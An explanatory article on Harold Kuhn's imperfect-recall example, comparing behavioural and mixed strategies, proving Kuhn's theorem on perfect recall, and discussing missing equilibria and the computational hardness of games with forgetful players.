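# Kuhn's imperfect-recall example: when behavioural strategies cannot match mixed strategies

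## Game trees, information sets and two ways to randomise

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. A player often gains by leaving some choices to chance, because this makes the player unpredictable. In a game with more than one move, the player can either draw one complete plan at random before play begins and follow it to the end, or randomise afresh at each decision. Around 1952–53 the American mathematician Harold Kuhn described a small two-player game in which a player who forgets something can secure less by randomising move by move than by drawing a whole plan. He also proved that this difference disappears for a player who forgets nothing, and published the proof in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953). Princeton University Press published his lectures on game theory, first given at Princeton University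 in 1952, as *Lectures on the Theory of Games* (2003).

### Trees and hidden moves

An extensive-form game is a game in the shape of a tree, which starts at a single point called the root. At each decision point, one player chooses an action, and each available action has its own branch. The game ends at a point with no outgoing branches, where each player receives a payoff, a number that measures how good that ending is for them. A complete play is one path from the root to an ending. Some points are chance moves, such as the deal of a card, where no player chooses and the branches have fixed probabilities. Because of chance moves and players' random choices, players usually compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the payoffs weighted by the probability of each ending.

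Matching Pennies is about the smallest game that needs all this apparatus. Ann and Bob each place a penny under one hand. If both coins show the same side, Bob pays Ann 1; otherwise Ann pays Bob 1. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum and each ending can be labelled with Ann's payoff alone. In the tree, Ann chooses heads or tails at the root, and each choice leads to a point where Bob has the same two options. The four endings are worth +1, −1, −1 and +1 to Ann.

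So far, nothing in the tree stops Bob from seeing Ann's coin, putting down the opposite side and winning every time. An information set adds that restriction. It is a group of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart, and diagrams usually mark it with a dotted line. Bob's two points form one information set, so he has to make a single choice for both. All points in an information set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the player could work out where they were from the options available. An information set can also represent simultaneous moves. The tree has to put Ann's move before Bob's, but since he learns nothing of it before he chooses, they might as well be moving at the same time.

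If Ann always puts down heads, Bob may put down tails, and she loses 1. If she instead puts down heads with probability p, her expected payoff is 2p − 1 when Bob chooses heads and 1 − 2p when he chooses tails. One of these is negative unless p = 1/2, where both are zero. If Bob randomises too, her expected payoff is an average of the same two numbers, so it cannot fall below the smaller one. Ann's guarantee, the highest expected payoff she can secure against every strategy of her opponent, is therefore 0. It is the maximum, over her strategies, of her minimum expected payoff over Bob's. The guarantee depends on which strategies she may use, and would be −1 if she could not randomise.

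### The strategy book

A pure strategy is a complete plan that names one action for each of a player's information sets. Kuhn pictured it as a book with one page for each information set. When play reaches an information set, the player turns to that page and takes the action written there. In Matching Pennies each player's book has a single page, so each player has two possible books. If Bob could see Ann's coin, he would have two information sets and a two-page book, which he could fill in four ways: always heads, always tails, copy Ann, or do the opposite of Ann.

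A pure strategy must specify an action at every information set, including those that the player's own earlier choices rule out. A poker player who plans to fold in the first round of betting must still specify an action for the second. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave out such actions and use a shorter "reduced form", since the omitted actions have no effect on play.

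A player can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, each of which specifies an action at every one of the player's information sets. The player draws one pure strategy before play and follows it throughout. A behavioural strategy (Kuhn wrote "behavior strategy") assigns each information set a probability distribution over the actions available there. The player draws an action on reaching the information set, independently of the draws at other sets. *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*, a textbook chapter by Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013), describes the same two options.

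As long as no play visits the same page twice, multiplying the probabilities of the actions in each book turns a behavioural strategy into a mixed one. Suppose there are two pages, each offering a choice of heads or tails. If the player chooses heads with probability 1/2 on page one and 1/3 on page two, then the book with heads on both pages has probability 1/6, heads-then-tails has 1/3, tails-then-heads has 1/6, and tails on both has 1/3. A behavioural strategy cannot reproduce every mixed strategy's distribution over books, because it draws the action on each page independently. For example, a mixed strategy can put probability 1/2 on the book with heads on both pages and 1/2 on the book with tails on both, so that the two pages always agree. With independent draws, if each page has some chance of heads and some chance of tails, the pages will sometimes disagree.

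### Thirteen cards

Kuhn wanted behavioural strategies for a practical reason: they can take far fewer numbers to specify than mixed strategies. In his card example, a player sees one of 13 possible cards and chooses between two actions, say bet and pass. A pure strategy chooses an action for each card, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 pure strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of them, and since the probabilities add up to 1, specifying it takes 8,191 numbers. A behavioural strategy takes only 13, the probability of betting with each card.

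The gap widens quickly. With 52 possible cards, a behavioural strategy would have 52 free numbers, but there would be about 4.5 quadrillion books. In general, the number of books is the product of the numbers of actions on the pages, while the number of free numbers in a behavioural strategy is a sum over the pages.

To tell whether the player loses anything by using 13 numbers instead of 8,191, we need a test for when two strategies are equivalent. Two strategies of a player are equivalent if they give every complete play the same probability, whatever the other players do. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, use the probabilities of reaching points in the tree instead, which amounts to the same condition.

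Two strategies for the same player can be compared without checking them against everything the other players might do, and Carminati and colleagues build this shortcut into their definitions. The probability of a complete play is a product, with one factor from each player and one from chance. Under a behavioural strategy, a player's factor is the product of the probabilities the player gave to their own actions along that play. Under a mixed strategy, it is the total probability of all the pure strategies that contain those actions. Two strategies are equivalent if they give the same factor for every play.

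In the card game, a mixed strategy might put probability 1/2 on the book with "bet" on all 13 pages and 1/2 on the book with "pass" on all 13. The behavioural strategy that bets with probability 1/2 on each page instead spreads its probability evenly over all 8,192 books. But any one play involves only one card, and so only one page. Whatever the card, the player bets with probability 1/2 under either strategy, so the two are equivalent. Every mixed strategy in this game has an equivalent behavioural strategy, which bets on each card with the total probability of the books that have "bet" on that card's page. Most of the 8,191 numbers needed to specify a mixed strategy describe correlations between pages, which cannot be observed in any play.

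Equivalent strategies earn the same expected payoff against every opponent, so they also secure the same amount. However, strategies that secure the same amount need not be equivalent. In Matching Pennies, "always heads" and "always tails" both secure −1 for Ann, but they lead to different plays.

### Perfect recall

The player in the card example had no earlier moves to remember, because each play reached only one page. When a play can pass through several pages, it matters what the player remembers on the later ones. A player has perfect recall if they always remember what they knew and did at their earlier moves. Kuhn's 1953 paper, as quoted by Foo and Schipper, describes such players as "allowed by the rules of the game to remember everything" they knew at previous moves and their own choices there.

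A player's record at a point where they move is the ordered list of their own information sets that play has already passed through, with the action they took at each. Carminati and colleagues define perfect recall as having the same record at every point within each of the player's information sets. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) explain in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* that if two points had different records, a player who remembered them could tell the points apart, so the points would not belong in the same information set. Other definitions have followed Kuhn's, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger note, but comparing records is the easiest test to use on a drawn tree.

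Bob passes the test in Matching Pennies because he has made no earlier move, so his record is empty at both of his points. Suppose the tree and the dotted line stay the same, but Ann makes both moves. She puts down a penny, forgets which side she chose, and puts down another. The record contains heads at one point in her second information set and tails at the other, so she fails the test, which means she has imperfect recall. A player also fails if she sees a red or a black card, passes in either case, and no longer knows the colour at her next move. Her two possible records then contain the same action but different information sets.

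In the most extreme form of imperfect recall, called absent-mindedness, the player does not know whether they have already moved, so one play can pass through the same information set twice. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022) point out in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* that Kuhn's own definition of a game excluded absent-mindedness, because he did not allow two points on the same play to share an information set.

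Perfect recall differs from perfect information, which means that every player knows all earlier moves whenever it is their turn. Bob has perfect recall without perfect information, because he never knew which side Ann's coin showed and so could not have forgotten it. Poker players who remember their own cards and bets but cannot see each other's cards are in the same position. However, every game of perfect information has perfect recall, as the University of Amsterdam lecture slides *Game Theory 2024* (2024) state, because each information set then contains a single point and there are no two records to compare.

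### Kuhn's agents

In *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli and Generoso (2021) object to Kuhn's phrase about what the rules allow players to remember. They argue that memory belongs to the person, and that it is unclear how rules could stop anyone from remembering what they saw and did. The rules determine what information players receive, but how much they remember depends on them. In tournament chess, for example, both players have access to a log of all the moves. Two amateurs in a friendly game see the board but have no log, and players of blind chess learn only the latest move and must remember the whole position. An ordinary information set does not separate the information a player receives from what the player remembers, so Battigalli and Generoso propose describing each on its own.

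Kuhn thought that the rules of a game may force a player to forget, and he introduced agents to make sense of this. An agent is an imagined person who acts for a player at one information set and knows only what that set reveals. The player in the card example would have 13 agents. The agents can be pictured in separate rooms. When play reaches an information set, the agent in that room chooses, and the others hear nothing about it. The player can therefore "forget" without any agent forgetting, because an agent who acts later was never in the earlier room.

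Bridge comes close to this. Two partners win and lose together, so they can be counted as a single player, but each sees cards that the other does not. Whenever the turn passes from one partner to the other, that player "forgets" one hand and "remembers" another, and the rules themselves cause this. Battigalli and Generoso's objection therefore has most force when the player is one human being with an ordinary memory. In Kuhn's own theory the agents were a secondary device, introduced, as Heymann and colleagues observe, to "personalize the interpretation". With perfect recall he no longer needed them, since one person who remembers everything can replace them all.

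With a behavioural strategy, each agent rolls a private die when their turn comes. With a mixed strategy, the agents meet before the game, draw one book together, and each take a page of it to their room. Carminati and colleagues treat mixed strategies as plans like this, which a team coordinates before play. Zheng and colleagues argue instead that coordinating actions across information sets tacitly requires memory, so players who forget should have only behavioural strategies. Which view is right depends on whether the player is a team or a single person. A team member has to remember only one page, whereas a single forgetful person has to carry the entire book through the game and could turn back to an earlier page to find the action they were supposed to have forgotten.

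## Kuhn's game and its three values

Section 3.7 of Kuhn's *Lectures on the Theory of Games* gives the example in this form. The game is zero-sum, and each payoff is what player 1 receives from player 2. Chance first picks the left or the right branch, with probability 1/2 each. On the left branch, player 1 moves first. He can continue or stop, and stopping ends the game with a payoff of 4. On the right branch, player 2 moves first. She can continue or stop, and stopping gives player 1 a payoff of −2.

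If either of them continues, player 1 makes the last move without knowing which branch he is on. He chooses between "risky", which yields 8 on the left branch and −6 on the right, and "safe", which yields 0 on the left and 2 on the right.

| | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | Player 1 | Player 2 |
| Payoff if that player stops | 4 | −2 |
| Payoff after continue, then risky | 8 | −6 |
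| Payoff after continue, then safe | 0 | 2 |

Player 1 has two information sets. One contains only his opening move on the left branch, and the other contains his last move on both branches. At the last move, his record on the left branch lists the opening move and the action "continue", while his record on the right branch is empty. He has imperfect recall because these records differ within one information set. On the left branch, he knew where he was when he continued but has forgotten by his last move. On the right branch, he has not moved before, and a player with perfect recall would infer from this that he was on the right.

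Player 1's strategy book therefore has two pages, which he can fill in four ways. Player 2 only chooses between stopping and continuing. The expected payoff for a pair of plans is the average of the payoffs on the two branches. For example, if player 1 plans to stop on the left and play safe at the last move, and player 2 continues, player 1 gets 4 on the left and 2 on the right, an average of 3. The pairs of numbers in the matrix list player 1's action on each page, with 1 for "stop" or "risky" and 2 for "continue" or "safe".

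| Player 1's plan | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1): stop, risky | 1 | −1 |
| (1,2): stop, safe | 1 | 3 |
| (2,1): continue, risky | 3 | 1 |
| (2,2): continue, safe | −1 | 1 |

Without any randomising, player 1 can secure 1, with either (1,2) or (2,1).

### Drawing a whole plan

Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin before the game and follows (1,2) on heads and (2,1) on tails. This guarantees him an expected payoff of 2, since he expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2 if player 2 stops and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 if she continues.

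No other mixed strategy guarantees player 1 more, because player 2 can stop with probability 1/2. Player 1's expected payoffs from the four plans in the matrix are then 0, 2, 2 and 0, and no mixture of the plans can have a higher expected payoff than the best one. The most player 1 can guarantee with mixed strategies is therefore 2.

### Randomising at each move

Now let player 1 use a behavioural strategy. He stops on the left branch with probability x and plays risky at the last move with probability y. Because he draws the two actions independently, the four plans have probabilities xy, x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and (1 − x)(1 − y). Weighting each column of the matrix by these probabilities gives his expected payoff:

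- If player 2 stops: xy + x(1 − y) + 3(1 − x)y − (1 − x)(1 − y) = 2x + 4y − 4xy − 1.
- If player 2 continues: −xy + 3x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 2x − 4xy + 1.

The second expression exceeds the first by 2 − 4y. When y is at most 1/2, player 2 does best to stop, and player 1 gets 2x(1 − 2y) + 4y − 1. Since 1 − 2y is not negative, his best choice is x = 1, which gives 2 − 4y + 4y − 1 = 1. When y is at least 1/2, she does best to continue, and he gets 2x(1 − 2y) + 1. Since 1 − 2y is not positive, his best choice is x = 0, which again gives 1. The most he can guarantee with behavioural strategies is therefore 1, which he could also guarantee without randomising.

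The payoffs on each branch show why he cannot guarantee an average above 1. He earns 8y on average if he continues on the left branch, and 2 − 8y on the right if player 2 continues there. When y is at most 1/2, continuing on the left earns him no more than the 4 he gets by stopping, and player 2 holds him to −2 on the right by stopping. His average is then at most 1. A higher y makes it worth continuing on the left, but player 2 then continues on the right, and 8y and 2 − 8y also average 1.

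With the coin, he avoids this trade-off. On the left branch he gets 4 or 8 with equal probability, an average of 6. On the right he gets −2 if player 2 stops, and if she continues he gets −6 or 2 with equal probability, which also averages −2.

### What the correlation recovers

If player 1 remembered the branch, he could continue and play risky on the left, which would give him 8, and play safe on the right. Player 2 would then stop on the right, since she would rather gain 2 than lose 2. He would secure an average of (8 − 2)/2 = 3. He could not secure more, because no payoff on the left exceeds 8 and player 2 can always limit him to −2 on the right. The game therefore has three values for player 1: 1 if he randomises move by move, 2 if he picks a whole plan at random, and 3 if he remembers.

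Write q11 for the probability of plan (1,1), and likewise for the other plans. With independent draws, q11·q22 and q12·q21 both equal xy(1 − x)(1 − y), so every behavioural strategy satisfies

q11·q22 = q12·q21.

The best mixed strategy violates this condition, since the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This alone does not prove that the mixed strategy has no behavioural equivalent. Mixed strategies in the 13-card example also had correlated pages, but no play could reveal the correlation.

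In Kuhn's game, a behavioural strategy equivalent to a given mixed strategy must match three of its probabilities: continuing on the left (1 − x = q21 + q22), playing risky on the right (y = q11 + q21), and continuing and then playing risky on the left ((1 − x)y = q21). Substituting the first two equations into the third, and using q11 + q12 + q21 + q22 = 1, gives the independence condition q11·q22 = q12·q21. A mixed strategy in this game therefore has a behavioural equivalent exactly when it satisfies this condition. The best mixture has no behavioural equivalent because it always plays risky after continuing on the left but only half the time at the last move on the right, and a behavioural strategy must use the same y in both places.

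Player 1 tosses the coin before chance moves, so he cannot infer the branch from the coin alone. At the last move, however, he can combine his plan with the fact that the game has reached that point. If his second page has "safe" on it, he must be following (1,2), under which he would have stopped on the left, so he is certainly on the right. If the page has "risky" on it and player 2 continues half the time, player 1 reaches the last move with this page with probability 1/4 on the left and 1/8 on the right, so the left branch has probability 2/3. Under a behavioural strategy, he draws his action at the last move independently of his opening move, so he can infer nothing about the branch from it.

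The dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* treats this as a general feature of games without perfect recall. Strategies in such games may contain information beyond what the information sets describe, and one type of this extra information occurs only in mixed strategies.

Correlating choices can recover all or only part of what a player loses by forgetting, depending on what the player forgot. *Solution for problem set 10*, a set of answers to course exercises, analyses a game in which player 1 chooses left or right twice but forgets the first choice before making the second. If the two choices differ, the payoff is 0. If they agree, it is 1 or 0, depending on whether they match a move by player 2. Player 1 secures 1/2 by choosing left twice or right twice, each with probability 1/2. With independent probabilities p and q of choosing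 left, player 1 can guarantee only the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. A player who remembered the first choice would also secure 1/2, so the mixed strategy recovers the entire loss. It can do so because player 1 forgot only their own action, which a plan can fix in advance. In Kuhn's game, player 1 also forgets a chance move, which no plan can fix in advance, and so recovers only half of the difference between 1 and 3.

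Player 2 is essential to the example because drawing a plan at random becomes valuable when an opponent would exploit a predictable one. A single forgetful player can also have mixed strategies that no behavioural strategy reproduces. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives a tree with four endings in which no behavioural strategy produces the probabilities 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2. But the player loses nothing as a result. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that the expected payoff of a mixed strategy in a one-player problem is an average over pure strategies, so at least one pure strategy does as well.

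### The missing equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Kuhn's game has one in mixed strategies, where player 1 tosses his coin to choose between (1,2) and (2,1) and player 2 stops with probability 1/2. The expected payoff is then 2.

The game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Let z be the probability that player 2 stops. Plan (1,2) then earns player 1 an expected 3 − 2z, and plan (2,1) earns him 1 + 2z. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more. He can play either plan as a behavioural strategy by setting x and y to 0 or 1, so he would get at least 2 in any equilibrium. But player 2 would also be playing her best reply, which holds him to 1 or less against any behavioural strategy, so no equilibrium can exist.

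The players' best replies form a cycle. When player 2 stops more than half the time, player 1's best reply is (2,1). Player 2 then prefers to continue, so player 1 switches to (1,2), and player 2 goes back to stopping. At z = 1/2 he is indifferent between (1,2) and (2,1), and he would have to mix them to keep her willing to randomise. But if he mixes them by independent draws, he sometimes plays (1,1) or (2,2), which earn 0 against z = 1/2. He would do better to play only (1,2) or only (2,1), and then she would no longer want to randomise.

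In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues state the general rule for two-player zero-sum games. For any family of strategies the players may use, an equilibrium exists exactly when the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee himself equals the lowest payoff to which player 2 can limit him. In Kuhn's game, these payoffs are 1 and 2 for behavioural strategies, so there is no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

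Piccione and Rubinstein credit Kuhn and the mathematician John Isbell with showing that equilibria in behavioural strategies may fail to exist. Wichardt's *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (2008) later gave another counterexample. Tewolde and colleagues retell a variation of it as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, when she has forgotten her first choice. If her two choices differ, or if the goalkeeper jumps to the side she shoots at, she gets −1; otherwise she scores and gets 3. This is the game in the course exercise, apart from the scale of the payoffs and the labels on the goalkeeper's moves. If both players pick each side half the time at every choice, the shooter averages 0. She could average 1 by always picking the same side at both points, but the goalkeeper would then jump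 to that side.

One response is to use a weaker definition of equilibrium. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, define four new kinds, all of which exist in every finite game. They build on Piccione and Rubinstein's approach, which treats a player as several selves, each of whom takes the others' behaviour as given. In Kuhn's game, if the probabilities x, y and z are all 1/2, player 1 gets 1. Changing x alone or y alone does not help him, so neither of his two selves has a reason to deviate. But he would get 2 if both changed together to play (1,2), so this combination is stable for the separate selves but is not a Nash equilibrium between the two players.

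### Can a forgetful player remember the plan?

A mixed strategy requires player 1 to remember how a coin landed before the game began, which may seem a strange assumption if he cannot remember which branch he was on a moment ago. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their analysis because, like Zheng and colleagues, they regard coordinating choices in this way as a form of memory.

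One answer is to treat player 1 as Kuhn's two agents, who toss the coin together beforehand. The agent who makes the last move then needs only the instruction on their own page. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar reading by Isbell, in which the player is an organisation of many agents with the same interests. The organisation gives them instructions in advance, but may have trouble passing messages between them or need to keep the instructions simple.

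For a single person the objection is stronger, though player 1 does not need a perfect memory of the coin to benefit from it. Suppose that at the last move he misremembers the toss with probability e, regardless of the branch. He then follows (1,2) and (2,1) with probability (1 − e)/2 each, and (1,1) and (2,2) with probability e/2 each. Player 1's expected payoff is 2(1 − e) whatever player 2 does. If he is wrong one time in ten, he still secures 1.8, and if his memory is no better than a guess, he is back to 1. Piccione and Rubinstein do not model a partly remembered strategy, but they list it among the problems they think need new analytical frameworks.

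Piccione and Rubinstein insist that a model should specify when the player decides and when he randomises. These choices of interpretation make no difference to the analysis with perfect recall, but they can change the result with imperfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out notes and other external memory aids, and ask how far a player can use what he knows now to influence what he will do after he has forgotten it.

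In Kuhn's game, being able to change his plan during play would raise player 1's guaranteed payoff from 2 to 3. Suppose he has drawn (1,2) and reaches his opening move. He now knows that he is on the left branch, where his plan will earn him 4. If he could rewrite both pages and follow (2,1) instead, he would get 8. A player who could do this would not need the coin. He could start every game with (1,2) and change it to (2,1) whenever he got the opening move, so that he would have "risky" on his second page on the left branch and "safe" on the right. He would secure 3, the same as a player who remembers the branch. The guarantee of 2 therefore assumes that he can still read his plan at the last move but cannot change it once the game has begun.

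## Why perfect recall removes the gap

Kuhn's theorem states that in a finite game, every mixed strategy of a player with perfect recall has an equivalent behavioural strategy. The theorem applies to each player separately, so the opponents need not have perfect recall. Every behavioural strategy of a player with perfect recall also has an equivalent mixed strategy, because no play visits one of the player's information sets twice. On a second visit, the player's record of past moves would be longer. The player can therefore guarantee exactly as much by randomising at each move as by drawing a whole plan at random.

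### Converting a mixed strategy

Say that a plan "allows" a point in the tree if it contains all of the player's own actions on the way there. Chance or the other players may still lead the game elsewhere, but the player's plan does not. A plan allows an information set if it allows at least one point in it. To convert a mixed strategy, set the probability of each action a at each information set I to

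(total probability of the plans that allow I and choose a there) ÷ (total probability of the plans that allow I).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Extensive Form Games* gives the same formula. It is the conditional probability that the player's plan chooses action a at information set I, given that the plan's earlier choices do not rule out reaching I. If the denominator is 0, the player never reaches I, so any probabilities will do there.

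For example, suppose a poker player can pass or bet, and must fold or call if they bet and the opponent raises. The player's mixed strategy gives probability 0.3 to pass-fold, 0.1 to pass-call, 0.2 to bet-fold and 0.4 to bet-call, so the player bets with probability 0.6. The player reaches the second decision only under the two betting plans, so the equivalent behavioural strategy calls there with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The player then bets and calls with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, as under the mixed strategy. If we counted all four plans at the second decision, the probability of calling would be 0.5, and the player would bet and call with probability only 0.3.

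### Why the fractions cancel

An information set can contain several points, and the formula has to give the same answer for all of them. A plan allows a point exactly when it contains every action in the player's record at that point. With perfect recall, the record is the same throughout an information set, so the same plans allow every point in it. Foo and Schipper prove this as a lemma before the theorem. The probabilities at each information set also add to 1, since every plan that allows the set chooses exactly one action there.

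Now take any complete play. Suppose it passes through the player's information sets I₁, I₂, …, I_L in that order, and the player takes the actions a₁, a₂, …, a_L. Write D_k for the denominator of the formula at I_k, and N_k for the numerator for action a_k. Two facts are enough for the proof:

- D₁ = 1, because the player has made no earlier move that could rule out I₁.
- N_k = D_{k+1}, because the plans that allow I_k and choose a_k there are exactly the plans that allow I_{k+1}. With perfect recall, the record at I_{k+1} is the record at I_k with one more entry, a_k at I_k.

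Under the behavioural strategy, the player's factor in the probability of the play is therefore

(N₁/1) × (N₂/N₁) × (N₃/N₂) × … × (N_L/N_{L−1}) = N_L.

Each numerator cancels with the next denominator, and only the last numerator, N_L, remains. This is the total probability of the plans that contain all the player's actions along this play, which is the player's factor under the mixed strategy. If some denominator is 0, the fraction before the first such denominator is also 0, and both strategies give the play probability 0. If the player does not move at all, both factors are 1. The factors for chance and the other players are the same under both strategies, so the two strategies are equivalent.

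This also explains why every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, which Kuhn's game lacks. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, and under perfect recall each player in turn can replace their mixed strategy with a behavioural one without changing any expected payoff. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, credit Kuhn with a related result: in a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, any pair of behavioural strategies that secure the players' guarantees is a Nash equilibrium.

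### Where the proof breaks in Kuhn's game

In Kuhn's game, player 1's best mixed strategy puts probability 1/2 each on (1,2), which means stop and safe, and (2,1), which means continue and risky. At the opening move, the formula gives "continue" a probability of 1/2. Player 1 reaches the last move on the left branch only if he continues, but on the right branch he has made no earlier move, so all four plans can reach that information set. The denominator is therefore 1, and the formula gives "risky" a probability of 1/2.

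Under the converted strategy, the left branch followed by "continue" and "risky" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Under the mixed strategy it has probability 1/4, because a player who continues always follows plan (2,1) and plays risky. The fractions do not cancel because the first numerator is the total probability of the plans that continue, 1/2, whereas the next denominator is the total probability of all four plans, 1. The converted strategy has x = y = 1/2, so it secures 1 instead of 2.

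Applying the formula to each point separately would give "risky" probability 1 on the left and 1/2 on the right. But player 1 cannot follow both instructions without knowing which branch he is on. If he knew the branch, the two points would be separate information sets, and the left branch followed by "continue" and "risky" would have probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4, as it should.

### The converse

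In 1953 Kuhn also proved the converse. If every mixed strategy of every player has an equivalent behavioural strategy, the game has perfect recall, provided that each decision point offers at least two actions. Foo and Schipper observe that well-known textbooks, and even Kuhn's own lecture notes, prove only the other direction.

The proviso excludes moves that involve no choice. Suppose Kuhn's game did not let player 1 stop on the left branch. His records at the last move would still differ, so he would still have imperfect recall. But he would have only one real decision, so he would have no choices to correlate, and every mixed strategy would have an equivalent behavioural strategy.

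To prove the converse, suppose that recall fails. Then some information set contains two points, n and m, such that the player makes a certain choice on the way to n but not on the way to m. Let a be an action at that information set, and mix two plans with probability 1/2 each. Under the first plan, n can be reached, but the player does not choose a at the information set. Under the second, m can be reached and the player chooses a there, but a different earlier choice rules out n. The mixture therefore reaches n with the right moves by others, but never continues from it with action a, while it can continue from m with action a. A behavioural strategy cannot reproduce this, because it must assign action a the same probability at both points.

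In Kuhn's game, n is player 1's last move on the left, m is his last move on the right, and a is "risky". The proof mixes the pure strategies (2,2) (continue and safe) and (1,1) (stop and risky). Player 1 then sometimes continues on the left but never plays risky there, and sometimes plays risky on the right. This mixture secures only 0, but it has no behavioural equivalent.

Foo and Schipper ask whether the theorem still holds when players can be unaware that some actions exist. Their model uses several trees, and the smaller ones leave out actions that a player has not thought of. A player's information set may lie in a smaller tree than the one that describes what is really happening.

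When players can be unaware of some actions, Foo and Schipper need a condition against false beliefs about the past, in addition to perfect recall, to guarantee that every mixed strategy has a behavioural equivalent. In one of their examples, player 2 is unaware of an action that player 1 has just taken. He can explain his position only by supposing that he made an earlier move himself, so he "remembers" a move he never made. This game satisfies their definition of perfect recall, yet it has a mixed strategy with no behavioural equivalent.

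The converse can fail even with the added condition. Foo and Schipper give a one-player example in which every information set contains a single point, so every mixed strategy has a behavioural equivalent. But the player's awareness changes between two moves on the same path, which violates their definition of perfect recall for games with several trees. They recover the converse by requiring each player's awareness to stay constant along every path. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since it means nobody can discover a new possibility during play.

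### Three requirements and infinite games

According to Ritzberger's *Recall in extensive form games*, perfect recall requires that players not forget what they knew, that they not forget what they did, and that their information sets have a consistent order. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, describe the last requirement as giving past, present and future an unambiguous meaning, and note that the three requirements are independent.

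Player 1 in Kuhn's game forgets what he knew, and the shooter in the penalty shoot-out forgets what she did. A player's information sets have no consistent order if one comes before another on some plays and after it on others, or if one can come before itself, as happens under absent-mindedness. Schlegel and Sun give the practical example of a person who submits transactions to a blockchain without knowing the order in which the network will process them.

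In an earlier discussion paper, *Perfect Recall*, Ritzberger argues that rationality alone does not imply a consistent order of information sets. If the order is given, however, he thinks one can argue that a rational player must have perfect recall. Assuming perfect recall therefore means assuming something about the structure of the game as well as the player's mind.

The proof above also assumes a finite game. If a player can offer any share between 0 and 1 of a sum, a mixed strategy may give each particular offer probability 0, and the formula then divides 0 by 0 at every later move. Aumann's *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* (1964) extended the theorem to infinite games. Heymann and colleagues later proved both directions of the theorem for continuous sets of actions, in a model that describes what each agent knows without a game tree.

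### Computing the guarantee

Perfect recall also makes guarantees easier to compute. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn's game knows the branch at his last move. Let c be the probability that he continues on the left, r the probability that he both continues and plays risky on the left, and y the probability that he plays risky on the right. His expected payoff on the left is 4(1 − c) + 8r. On the right it is −2 if player 2 stops and 2 − 8y if she continues. These expressions are linear, and so are the constraints 0 ≤ r ≤ c ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. Finding his guarantee is therefore a linear program, and computers can solve linear programs efficiently even when they are large. The solution is c = r = 1 and y = 0, which secures 3, as before.

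If player 1 forgets which branch was taken, he must play risky with the same probability on both, which adds the constraint r = cy. This constraint contains the product of two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear.

The difference between perfect and imperfect recall matters in large games. In 1992 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed that a computer can find the behavioural guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the tree. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall, which makes it at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known polynomial-time method.

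Forgetting can make a game hard to solve because it forces a player to give consistent answers to many questions. One standard NP-hard problem starts with a logical formula made up of clauses, each of which names three true-or-false variables and requires at least one of them to have a specified value. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. In the game version, chance picks a clause and the player chooses values for its three variables, one at a time. The player has one information set per variable and does not know which clause chance picked, so a plan must give each variable the same value in every clause. If the payoff is 1 for satisfying the clause and 0 otherwise, the player can secure an expected payoff of 1 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

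Hansen and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard with a single player and no chance moves. In their version, the player picks the clause through a series of left-or-right choices, all in one information set, and then forgets it. In each successive pair of choices, left-right stands for 0, right-left stands for 1, and two equal choices end the game with a payoff of 0. Left-right and right-left are equally likely whatever the player's probability of choosing left, so the player cannot favour an easy clause. With m clauses, the best expected payoff is 1/m if some assignment satisfies the formula, and less if none does.

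Hansen and colleagues point out that the best pure strategy in these one-player games takes linear time to find, so it is randomising that makes the games hard. They also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player zero-sum game without perfect recall has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

The best probabilities may also be irrational, so no fraction can express them exactly. Koller and Megiddo gave a two-player example, and Hansen and colleagues a simpler one with a single player, who chooses left or right three times at the same information set. The payoff is −2 for three lefts, −1 for three rights, and 0 for any other sequence. If p is the probability of left, the expected payoff is −2p³ − (1 − p)³, which is highest at p = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Complexity results therefore usually concern the yes-or-no question of whether the player can secure at least a given amount.

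### Forgetting as polynomial optimisation

The payoff in this last example is a polynomial in p, and in general a player's expected payoff is a polynomial in the action probabilities. It is a sum over the endings of the tree, where each term is a payoff multiplied by the probabilities of the actions that lead to it. The probabilities at one information set cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the possible choices form a simplex, which is a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three. A behavioural strategy picks one point from the simplex at each information set, so finding the best one in a single-player problem means maximising a polynomial over a product of simplices.

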